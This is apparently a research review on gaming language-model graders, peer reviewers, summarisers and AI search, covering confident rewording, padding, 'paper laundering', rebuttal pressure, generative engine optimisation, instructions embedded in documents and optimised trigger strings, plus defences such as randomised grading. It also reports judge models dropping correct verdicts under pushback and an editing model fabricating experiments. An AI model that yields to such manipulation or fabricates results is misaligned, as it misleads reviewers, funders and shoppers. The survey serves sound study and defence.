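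Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparison with the original papers suggests that the models mainly penalise hedging, although the researchers conclude that the models reward confident rhetoric. All six models rated the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged versions also differed more from the originals, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models that the researchers tested this way, whereas adding boosters to the hedged versions did not reliably raise them. Stronger wording therefore has little benefit for a paper that is already fairly direct, but cautious wording may lower a paper's score.

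A grader may have good reason to consider hedges. In an ordinary paper, "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy", and it can indicate that the evidence is thin. In this experiment, the evidence was the same in both versions, so the added hedges gave no information about its strength.

The researchers also compared wording typical of native and non-native English writers, with correct grammar in both. None of the six models significantly favoured either. To check that the test could detect such a preference, they told the models to place substantial weight on linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. An operator who adds a similar instruction to a grading prompt could unintentionally disadvantage non-native writers.

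### Formatting and model-written prose

Formatting can have a larger effect than wording. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test in which five models compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. The order of the two texts, a major concern in earlier research, made almost no difference.

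Many authors now have a model polish their writing, which can also raise the score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models rewrote each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers once, without seeing any reviews. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across four rewriting prompts and three reviewing models. A model may rate polished text higher because it is easier to read. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) gives some evidence against this explanation. Abstracts rewritten to raise their ratings were slightly less predictable to an older language model, GPT-2 XL, than the originals, although predictability is only a rough measure of readability.

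Models may also favour text that resembles their own. In the experiment with 60 papers, GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. A direct test has to allow for the possibility that a model's own answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by comparing the scores a model gives its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. Models such as Llama 3.1 8B scored their own answers too highly by this standard, but larger models generally showed less bias.

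*LLM-REVal* (2025) is weaker evidence of a preference for model-written papers. After two rounds of revision in response to model reviews, the reviewing system had accepted every model-written paper, while 5% of the human-written ones remained rejected after five rounds. But the two groups were different papers, so the rejected ones may have been worse. The first round of revision also raised the two groups' ratings by similar amounts, 0.30 points for model-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones.

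### Padding, spelling errors and vague answers

Students could influence older essay-scoring programs, which relied on features such as vocabulary variety and parts of speech, with much cruder methods. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites a 2002 study of the scoring program e-rater as evidence that repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could inflate scores. Stock phrases such as "on the other hand" also had an outsized effect. Later neural systems can have the same weakness. In a 2025 test by Ravindran and Choi, writing out the same answer twice in one submission raised the score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

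Walsh and Ivan tried the same trick on a newer system that scores short answers about handling difficult situations, such as a dispute between two students leading a project. GPT-5-series models check each answer for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression formula turns these features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers, which averaged 54 words and a score of 3.11.

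| Change to the answer | New average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |
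| Answer to another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |

Repetition lowered the score, and restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without raising it. The stock sentence raised the score slightly, but it also describes relevant behaviour, so part of the gain may be legitimate. A student who memorises a good answer about teamwork and uses it for a different teamwork question loses 0.73 points on average, but still scores higher than with an answer about another skill.

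Writing style had a small effect on scores. When a model rewrote the answers at different reading levels, the average score was 2.89 for the simplest versions and 3.22 for the most complex. Walsh and Ivan consider such differences minor, and scores on a test of teamwork should not depend on reading level. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, so an independent study would be useful.

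*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that only check whether a response agrees with a reference answer. Two models answered 3,565 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks in their own words. For each question, the models wrote a normal answer of three or four sentences and three manipulated ones: a long answer of 10 to 15 sentences, one that listed several possibilities when the model was unsure, and one that gave the correct answer and then contradicted it. Four fairly small models graded the answers.

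Khatore and colleagues report that the manipulated answers generally scored lower than the normal ones. One reason is that the instruction to be vague could remove correct content. One model's normal answer to a question about lithium's spectrum said that the wavelengths were one ninth of hydrogen's. Its vague answer said only that they were shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. A lower score for the vague answer is correct, and it doesn't show how the grader would treat a vague answer that kept the figure.

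They also found that binary scoring ("correct" or "incorrect") was harder to manipulate than a continuous scale from 0 to 1. On the harder benchmark, listing several possibilities succeeded in 0% to 9% of cases with binary scoring and 13% to 49% with continuous scoring. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counted as a success on the continuous scale, whereas a binary success required a change from "incorrect" to "correct". Judged by effect size, the tactic worked better under continuous scoring in only 10 of 16 combinations of grader, answering model and question type. With one of the answering models, continuous scores rose slightly in seven of eight cases, by up to d = 0.22. The smallest grader, Gemma 2 2B, was an exception because it sometimes accepted every answer.

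### Why the results differ

The graders that resisted these tricks had narrower tasks. A grader with a reference answer checks whether the response contains a particular fact, and padding does not add that fact. Walsh and Ivan's system looks for specific behaviours, so restating the scenario adds nothing that it counts. Similarly, in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), models with a detailed rubric scored wordy answers high, close to other good answers, but marked factual errors down sharply.

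A reviewer asked about a paper's originality or overall merit has no such list to check and must infer these qualities from the text, including how confidently it makes its claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that confident wording brought more favourable comments in the reviews on methodology, theory and contribution, as well as on presentation. Literary quality is even harder to define. AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern* (2026) reports that the researcher Christoph Heilig found that GPT models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense highly, even with reasoning switched on.

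The tricks also differed between these studies. Khatore and colleagues didn't test confident rewriting, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't test padding. Padding can work on a grader with broad criteria, as it did at some lengths in the test of Alibaba's commercial grader.

A reference alone doesn't guarantee that a grader will resist manipulation either. Zhao and colleagues' graders accepted many empty answers even though they had the correct answer. Xu and colleagues' graders gave rewritten peer reviews higher scores even though they had another review for comparison. A reference is most useful when it determines what a correct response must contain. "One ninth" does this for the lithium question, but one review of a paper doesn't determine what another good review should contain.

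## Rewriting a document in response to the grader

An author can use a grader's scores or comments to decide what to change next, and weigh each change against the effort it takes. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies people who alter their documents or behaviour because an algorithm will judge them.

### The author's choice as a calculation

Suppose an author has a document x and could submit an altered version x′ instead. The new version would receive the score s(x′), which is worth v(s(x′)) to the author. Producing it would cost c(x, x′) in time, money or risk. The author submits the version that maximises

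v(s(x′)) − c(x, x′).

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) describes the standard form of this model, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. The operator first chooses a grading rule. Authors learn the rule, and each then makes the best response to it. The operator should therefore judge a rule by how accurately it scores the documents that authors write in response to it.

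For example, two papers deserve scores of 7 and 6. The same manipulation would raise either score by 1.5 points, and each point is worth one unit to the paper's author. The stronger paper's author has less time and more at risk, so that author loses 2 units by manipulating the grader, while the other loses only 0.5.

| Paper | True quality | Gain | Cost | Gain minus cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
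| Stronger | 7 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 7 (no manipulation) |
| Weaker | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 7.5 (manipulation) |

Only the weaker author manipulates, which reverses the ranking. If manipulation reduced each author's payoff by 0.5, both would use it, and their scores of 8.5 and 7.5 would stay in the right order.

A pass mark changes who has a reason to manipulate the grader. Suppose the mark is 7 and manipulation raises a score by 1.5 points. An author whose paper deserves 7 or more passes without it, and one whose paper deserves 5 would still fail with 6.5. Only authors whose papers deserve between 5.5 and 7 can gain, so manipulated papers should cluster just above the mark.

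Scores also become less informative when some authors can raise them more easily than others. Suppose half of all papers deserve 6 and half deserve 7.5. If every author can easily add 1.5 points, the scores are 7.5 and 9, and the operator can subtract 1.5 from each. If only half of the authors in each group can do so, a paper that scores 7.5 is equally likely to be an unmanipulated good paper or a manipulated weak one, and no correction to the score can separate them. Frankel and Kartik (2019) call this effect muddling and show that it reduces the information available in a market, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

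Language models have made rewriting easy for nearly everyone, but some authors still gain more from it than others. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) had eight models improve 50 résumés from people in a matching occupation and 50 from people in other occupations. An open-source program then rated how relevant each résumé was to a job advertisement. For a product manager's job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified résumés to the level of unedited qualified ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B made no significant difference on average. These are old models, but the gap between better and worse ones matters as much as differences in effort, because two applicants can spend the same few minutes and gain different numbers of points.

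Few authors will work through a formula, but many may ask a language model for advice. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were not shown the decision rule, advised them on how to divide their effort. In most settings, scores rose on average by about as much as the formula predicted, or more. The models spread effort more evenly than the formula did, so the formula predicts a group's behaviour better than an individual's. The data were tables of features such as education and income, not texts.

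### Ten rounds of review and revision

Hatzel and colleagues simulated authors who revise a paper repeatedly in response to a grader. Each of their 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review went through ten rounds. In each round, Qwen3.6-35B wrote a review with an overall score from 1 to 5. The same model then picked one criticism and proposed one edit to answer it. Next, it checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the text to be replaced was in the paper. If either check failed, the paper stayed unchanged for that round.

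The researchers adapted a classification of Wikipedia edits to define 18 permitted types, which fall roughly into three groups:

- ordinary editing, such as correcting grammar, clarifying a point, checking citations or restructuring the paper
- rhetoric, such as stronger adjectives, more confident wording, or presenting a weakness as a deliberate choice
- fabrication, which covers experiments nobody ran, improved results, invented evidence and invented literature

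The researchers compared three settings. The cosmetic setting, which they call "constrained", prohibited changes to the meaning. The default setting was meant neither to prohibit nor to encourage deeper changes. The adversarial setting allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, and it was the only setting in which the model could fabricate. As a baseline, they had the model review the unedited papers again. The table compares the first score with the score after ten rounds.

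| Setting | Papers | Higher | Same | Lower | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | all | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| | accepted | 28% | 45% | 28% | −0.01 |
| | rejected | 26% | 45% | 29% | −0.07 |
| Cosmetic | all | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| | accepted | 33% | 43% | 24% | 0.13 |
| | rejected | 42% | 39% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Default | all | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| | accepted | 32% | 43% | 25% | 0.10 |
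| | rejected | 28% | 46% | 26% | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | all | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |
| | accepted | 33% | 35% | 32% | 0.03 |
| | rejected | 40% | 38% | 23% | 0.24 |

In the best-known result, cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% also scored higher without any edits because the model's scores vary between runs. In separate tests with the same model and reviewing prompt, 79% of papers did not get the same score in all three reviews. Cosmetic editing therefore increased the share of papers whose scores rose by about 9 percentage points, or about 87 papers. It also reduced the number whose scores fell, from 277 to 220. The average gain was small but statistically significant for both accepted and rejected papers.

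This randomness can mislead an author who keeps whichever draft scored best. Suppose a grader gives the same paper 2.5 or 3 with equal probability. Ten reviews of the unchanged paper would almost certainly include a 3. An author who had made a small edit before each review might credit one of those edits for the 3, but the real grader would be just as likely to give that draft 2.5.

Allowing the adversarial editor to fabricate helped less than the researchers had expected. The editor mostly invented extra experiments and rarely used other kinds of fabrication, and its gains were significant only for rejected papers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented experiments contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training discouraged bolder inventions. The percentages reported for this editor fit a sample of 660 papers, not 984, so it may not have been tested on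 the same papers as the other settings.

The same model wrote the reviews, edited the papers and gave the final scores. The researchers did not test whether the edited papers would also score higher with another model or with people, so an author who doesn't know which grader a conference uses can't count on the same gain.

### Paper laundering

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* provides better evidence on transfer. It uses the term "paper laundering" for a fully automated rewrite that raises AI review scores without improving the science. The rewriting model received a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and produced a new version in a single step. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

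Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and they rose significantly in nearly all of the 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Random variation can't easily explain this, because the researchers chose the 60 papers at random, and noise alone would lower as many scores as it raised. Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, but scores also rose when the reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the benefit carried over to another developer's model.

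It is less clear that style produced the gain. One of the four prompts included an instruction to jailbreak the reviewer, which is a different kind of attack. The researchers counted words and found that the rewrites used more emphatic words, such as "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that added hedges tend to lower scores, so the hedges probably didn't cause the rise. Some edits also changed the content, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support.

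Hatzel and colleagues object that the laundering prompt did not limit the model to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged substantial revisions. They based their default setting on that prompt but removed instructions that could lead to deeper changes, and found no significant gain. Their experiment was not a direct replication because they used a different model, made one small edit at a time instead of rewriting the whole paper, and worked with transcripts that lacked the figures.

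The prompts in their appendix complicate the comparison further. The "constrained" prompt begins with an instruction to rewrite the entire paper and address every concern, and only later prohibits changes of meaning. The "default" prompt contains an instruction to make minor edits that leave the core meaning alone. The two settings therefore differed less than their names suggest. If the labels were swapped, the significant gain came from the prompt that more closely resembles the laundering prompt, and the two studies largely agree.

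### Did the papers improve?

The score alone can't show whether a rewritten paper improved. Textual changes can benefit readers, even though the defence of the term "laundering" is that the changes were purely textual, with no new experiments, and aimed at the reviewing model's preferences. If a paper names its tuning dataset only in an appendix and the editor moves this into the main text, a careful human reviewer might also raise the score. Clarification was the most common edit in the cosmetic and default settings, and the cosmetic editor also often restructured papers. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the higher scores came from gaming the reviewing model.

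Xie and colleagues separate improvement from gaming with two functions: f(x), the score from the decision rule, and h(x), the person's true qualification. Some features, such as a job applicant's education, affect both. Others, such as previous salary, affect only f, so changing them is gaming. Researchers can calculate h in a simulation because they defined it, but for a scientific paper they need other evidence of quality.

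Blind human review would test whether a rewrite improved the document or only gamed the grader. Each reviewer would score either the original or the rewrite without knowing which it was. If the model's scores rose and the reviewers' scores did not, the rewrite probably gamed the model. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study but consider it virtually impossible to repeat the actual review process after an edit.

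A separate experiment would need many papers because human reviewers often disagree. The correlation between reviewers in this dataset is 0.264. At that level, with one reviewer for each version, researchers would need about 290 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in scores of one fifth of a standard deviation. With 60 papers, they could easily miss a rise of that size, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that there is none.

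Tests of understanding might be more precise. Researchers could ask readers to state a paper's main result, list its assumptions or reproduce a calculation, using either the original or the rewritten version. More correct answers from readers of the rewrite would show that the clarifications had worked. Researchers could also compare every number and claim in the two versions, since invented content might make a paper seem clearer but less accurate.

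Scores from other models are weaker evidence of improvement. If a gain appears with only one grader, it probably depends on that grader's quirks. But a gain with several graders could mean either that the paper improved or that the models share a bias.

If every author used the same kind of rewriting, their papers could also become more alike without any author gaining a lasting advantage. Laundered abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals, a large effect relative to the spread (d = 1.02).

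### Challenging a verdict

At many conferences, authors can also reply to a review before the final decision. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether a model changes its verdict when someone argues with it. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two chatbot answers was better in each of 100 pairs. The researchers then continued the conversation without changing the chatbot answers.

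The model rarely changed its verdicts when nobody argued against them. When the researchers repeated the grading, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then argued for the answer that the model had rejected, either by expressing doubt, by claiming that experts disagreed, or by giving reasons. The model reversed 49% of its verdicts overall, and 74% after the claim about experts.

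Human preferences were available for 86 pairs. Judged against those preferences, the model reversed 54% of its wrong verdicts and 45% of its right ones. Because most of the original verdicts were right, 64% of the reversals made the result worse. The model's stated confidence did not help identify which verdicts were likely to be reversed, because it was always at least 70 out of 100.

In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the model's verdict, so some challenges supported it. The model reversed 19.4% of its verdicts, but it favoured the answer named in the challenge no more often than after neutral reconsideration. It apparently reversed its verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it. If half of the challenges opposed the verdict, about 18% of those succeeded, compared with 49% in the first test. The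 49% figure may therefore overstate how well a challenger can steer the model.

Authors could still benefit from a grader that reverses its verdicts at random when challenged, because only those with an unfavourable verdict have a reason to challenge it. If 100 rejected authors each challenge the decision and 18 succeed, all 18 changes are towards acceptance, even though the grader is not biased towards the challenger's side.

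The study used short chatbot answers and challenges that offered little new evidence, so its percentages may not apply to rebuttals about scientific papers. A good rebuttal may point to a table that the grader overlooked, in which case an operator would want the verdict to change. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the grader to identify a substantive error before it revises a preference, but they did not test this. An operator could also give the paper and the rebuttal to a fresh grader that has not seen the first verdict.

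### Grading rules that expect manipulation

Operators often keep the grading rule secret and update it when authors learn to exploit it. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that repeated updating can work poorly and may never settle on a stable rule. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding the rule could considerably reduce its accuracy under certain assumptions. Operators can instead choose a rule that stays accurate after authors respond to it.

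Björkegren and colleagues make a scoring rule harder to manipulate by giving less weight to features that are easy to change. Suppose a score rises by β points for each unit of some feature, and changing the feature by a units takes effort equivalent to ca²/2 points. The author maximises βa − ca²/2, so the best change is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Halving β therefore cuts this gain to a quarter. The adjusted rule fits unmanipulated data a little worse than an unadjusted one, but it fits better once people know the rule and respond to it.

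The researchers tested the method on phone use, not text, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and predicted characteristics such as income. The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular behaviours, to learn how hard each was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than the variation in call length. The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23% on average, but reduced the new method's accuracy by only about 8%.

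A similar approach could suit a grader that checks for separate features and combines them with a formula, like Walsh and Ivan's system for short answers. The operator would have to measure how easily authors can fake each feature. A language model that reads an essay and returns one number has no feature weights to adjust. The method also leaves out behaviours that improve the outcome itself, such as learning more in order to score higher, which is not cheating.

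Randomised classifiers instead discourage manipulation by making authors uncertain which rule they will face. The operator publishes several rules and the probability of each, then draws one separately for every author. Suppose a pass is worth 1 unit, and manipulating a document to satisfy either of two rules takes effort equivalent to 0.7 units. With one known rule, the author gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and manipulates. If the operator tosses a coin to choose between the two, manipulating for one rule gives a 50% chance of passing and an expected result of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Manipulating for both gives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the author does better by leaving the document alone.

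Geary and Gouk prove that a random mix of rules can beat any single rule under two conditions. The best single rule must still make errors, and there must be two equally good rules to which authors have no best response in common. The best mix never does worse than the best single rule, because the operator can give that rule a probability of 1. However, the proof assumes that the grader makes fewer errors when authors adapt their documents less. This makes sense for undeserving authors, but a deserving author who had to adapt a document to pass could fail under a mix.

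Easy manipulation undermines the scheme. If the effort of satisfying each rule is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the author gains 0.2 from manipulating for one rule and 0.4 from manipulating for both. The author gains even more if a single edit satisfies both rules. Choosing at random between two language models may therefore achieve little if both reward the same confident style. The result is theoretical, and an operator would have to explain to authors why the same document could pass or fail by chance.

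Cohen and colleagues instead give everyone the benefit of rewriting. In their "two-ticket" scheme, the employer has its own model rewrite every résumé it receives and considers both versions. Suppose the employer uses the higher score and interviews applicants who score at least 80. Two equally qualified people have original résumés that score 76. One uses an expensive model and submits a version that scores 84, while the other uses a free model and submits one that scores 77. If the employer's model raises the second résumé to 83, both people get an interview. The first applicant gains little from a second rewrite, because repeated rewriting barely changed the scores in the researchers' tests.

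This reduces the inequality that makes scores hard to interpret, and the employer doesn't need to know who used which model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme improves both fairness and accuracy when the employer accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. As the number of rewrites grows, the decision no longer depends on which model an applicant could use. They also report improvements in a case study with real résumés. The theory assumes that rewriting changes style but not facts. They inspected some rewrites and found no invented facts, but an employer would need to check its own model's rewrites, since applicants can't correct mistakes in a version that only the employer sees.

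An operator might instead try to detect and penalise model-written text. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) analyses what happens when authors adapt to this. In its model, each author decides how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result to avoid detection. Authors value quality but also want to save effort and avoid the penalty.

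A detector can lead some authors to use language models more. Suppose that giving a model another tenth of the work adds 3 units of quality through better content but loses 4 through clichés, so an author who faces no detector wouldn't do it. An author who faces one has to remove clichés from the whole text anyway, and removing a few more takes extra effort equivalent to only 1 unit of quality. Giving the model the extra work then brings a net gain of 2 units.

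Quality can also fall even when the detector targets a feature that makes texts worse, because some authors respond by using the model less and lose its help with parts of the work it does better than they do.

In the model, the detected feature rises when authors gain access to language models and falls when detection begins. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the frequency of many words in arXiv abstracts, and the pattern was more common after language models spread than in earlier periods. An operator who sees fewer words typical of language models in submissions therefore can't conclude that authors have stopped using language models to write them.

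## Documents written to be summarised or ranked

Many models that read documents summarise or compare them instead of scoring them. A manager asks for a short summary of a report, or a shopper asks a search assistant which coffee machine to buy, and the model selects what to mention. An author then aims to get a claim into the summary, keep a weakness out, soften the summary's tone, or have the document cited before its rivals.

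Each aim needs its own measure. Model output varies between runs, so each measure compares many outputs from before an edit with many from after it.

- The inclusion rate is the share of summaries that contain a particular claim.
- The omission rate is the share of summaries that leave out a particular weakness.
- The change in tone is the average tone rating after the edit minus the average before it. The raters shouldn't know which version they are reading.
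- The change in rank is the document's old position among the citations minus its new one. A move from fourth to second is +2.

### A misleading summary of a true report

Suppose a charity runs a reading course for 300 pupils. On the first test, 200 of them average 60 points and the other 100 average 45, so the overall average is 55. The 100 weaker readers then drop out. The other 200 learn nothing and average 60 again on the last test. The charity can truthfully write that the average score rose from 55 to 60.

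A plain report would mention the drop-outs next to this rise, because they explain it. But a charity that expects funders to read only a model's summary could arrange the same facts differently while keeping every sentence true. It could put the rise in the title, the opening paragraph and the conclusion, add more figures about it, and quote a pleased head teacher. The report would mention that 300 pupils took the first test and 200 took the last only once, in an appendix, and leave the reader to work out that 100 had dropped out.

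Suppose a model then summarises each version 20 times. It mentions the drop-outs in 17 summaries of the plain version and 3 of the rearranged one, so the omission rate rises from 15% to 85%. A funder who reads a summary that omits the drop-outs will probably believe that the course works.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) distinguishes a deceptive source from a truthful one that omits more than 40% of its material, and describes tests with both.

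The charity relied on placement, repetition, figures and a quotation. It could also have embedded an instruction, which works the same way on a summariser as on a grader. Gharami and colleagues describe tests by Lian and colleagues, who put instructions in Word files and uploaded them to seven major chat services. A single sentence in the middle of a document could replace or bias the summary.

Most measurements of the other methods come from search experiments. These show how a model treats one document among several, so they are only indirect evidence about which sentences of a single report will appear in its summary.

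### Generative engine optimisation

A search assistant retrieves web pages, and a language model then writes an answer that cites some of them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, coined the term "generative engine optimisation" for editing a page to make it more visible in such answers. They measured visibility as the page's share of the answer:

words in sentences that cite the page / words in all sentences.

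If a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally. Their main measure also gives less weight to sentences further down the answer.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 1,000 test queries and had it write five answers. They then had a model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways. Adding quotations worked best and raised the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) notes that people often repeat this result as a general promise about ChatGPT. The experiment didn't test whether a search engine would find the page, because the model always received it.

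The edits also changed more than style. In one example, the rewriting model added a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this edit as adding no substantial new information, but the figure was either new information or a fabrication. Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on whether the edits were true.

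*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these rewrites again on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, from product descriptions to news. It measured the change in citation rank instead of the share of words. The table compares the two studies, using the newer study's results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Edit | Share of answer (19.3% without edits), Aggarwal and colleagues | Change in rank, retail products, Puerto and colleagues | Change in rank, web questions, Puerto and colleagues |
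|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.07 | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Put a summary at the top | not tested | +0.36 | +0.10 |
| Move the document to first place in the model's input | not tested | +2.77 | +0.87 |

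Only three of 54 combinations of method and type of text improved the rank significantly, all for products. None did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even adding a summary at the top of the document, the most effective edit for retail products, left the rank unchanged in 61% of cases and lowered it in 13%. Moving the document to the front of the model's input had a far larger effect, but the search engine controls that order.

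Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of measure, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. They also say the older study's position-adjusted results agree with theirs. However, eight of the nine rewrites in that study raised the position-adjusted score, so the different models and documents probably matter too.

The quality of the original text may be another reason. *Think Before Writing* (2026) reports that standard rewrites raised the average visibility of human-written pages from 18.7% to 19.7%, but lowered the average for pages written by a language model. Polishing helps a page less if it is already fluent, as more pages now are.

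A page's relevance to the question seems to matter more than general polish. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes Bajemon and Rochet's re-test on modern engines, in which general page scores only weakly predicted citation order and relevance to the query predicted it much better. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) presents a method that diagnoses why a model doesn't cite a page and then repairs that fault. In one test, the repaired pages reached a citation rate of 70.6%, 6.4 percentage points higher than with rule-based rewriting. The repairs also preserved much more of the original text. An edit that answers the reader's question more directly may be an improvement rather than manipulation.

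### Product descriptions written to win recommendations

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used the kind of automated search that finds trigger phrases for graders. They gave Llama 2 descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. One of the machines cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. After they added an optimised string to that machine's description, the model usually recommended it first.

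The string's effect depended on the order of the products. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials and usually left it unchanged in the rest. They also tested an $89 machine that usually came second. With shuffled lists, a string optimised for one order raised that machine's rank about as often as it lowered it. Strings optimised on shuffled lists were more reliable for both machines.

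Later attacks worked on commercial systems. Martinez reports that Nestaas and colleagues (2025) tested pages with embedded instructions on Bing, Perplexity and assistants that choose between plug-ins. In one test, the recommendation rate for a fictitious camera rose from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages and the products have changed since, so these figures don't measure how vulnerable today's systems are.

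A seller can also add an endorsement or a claim of popularity. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) defines this as a bias if the addition changes the model's choice but not the product's quality. An expert's genuine endorsement might deserve some weight, so a fair test has to use endorsements that carry no information.

### Live search engines

On the open web, a page has to pass several stages before a model can cite it. Martinez writes the overall probability as

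P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved).

Suppose an assistant searches the web to answer half of all questions, retrieves a certain page in 40% of those searches, and cites the page 30% of the times it retrieves it. The page's overall chance of being cited is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. A rewrite raises the citation rate after retrieval to 40% but makes the page harder to find, so the retrieval rate falls to 25%. The overall chance is now 5%, but a test that always gave the model the page would show a large improvement.

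Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how optimising pages affects their visibility in SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system with 171,003 documents. Martinez reports that optimising only the main text reduced the pages' presence among the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

Live engines are also unstable, so it is difficult to tell whether an edit worked. Martinez cites a 45-day test by Schulte and colleagues (2026), who ran a small set of Swiss queries on four engines. ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Of the sources an engine gave on either of two days, only about 34–42% appeared on both. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) cites similar instability in Google's AI products after minor changes to a question.

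Website visit counts can also be misleading. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied a site with some optimised pages. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold overall, but visits to the unedited pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, they estimated that the edits had multiplied visits by 1.82. However, a check that assigned the edits to other dates did not rule out chance (p = 0.16). In the surveyed studies, Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect on discovery or visits across platforms.

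A cited source doesn't necessarily influence what the answer says. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates the selection of a source from its contribution to the answer. An author who wants a particular claim repeated therefore has to measure how often answers include the claim, as well as how often they cite the page.

### Repeated competition

An edit that works against one set of rival texts may fail against another. Smirnov (2026, *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*) trained a small model to rewrite the short snippets that search engines show under each result. Another model, usually GPT-4.1-nano, then chose three of seven to ten results for a shopping query. Training failed when the rewriter was given only the snippet it had to rewrite, but worked when it was also given the rival snippets. Without a length limit, the rewriter learned to make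 its snippet longer than the others. This was a simulation, and real search engines limit snippet length.

Rivals can adopt the same edit. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain shrank as more documents used a method. This is partly because one document in a fixed list can move up only if another moves down, so if every document uses the method, the average change in rank must be zero.

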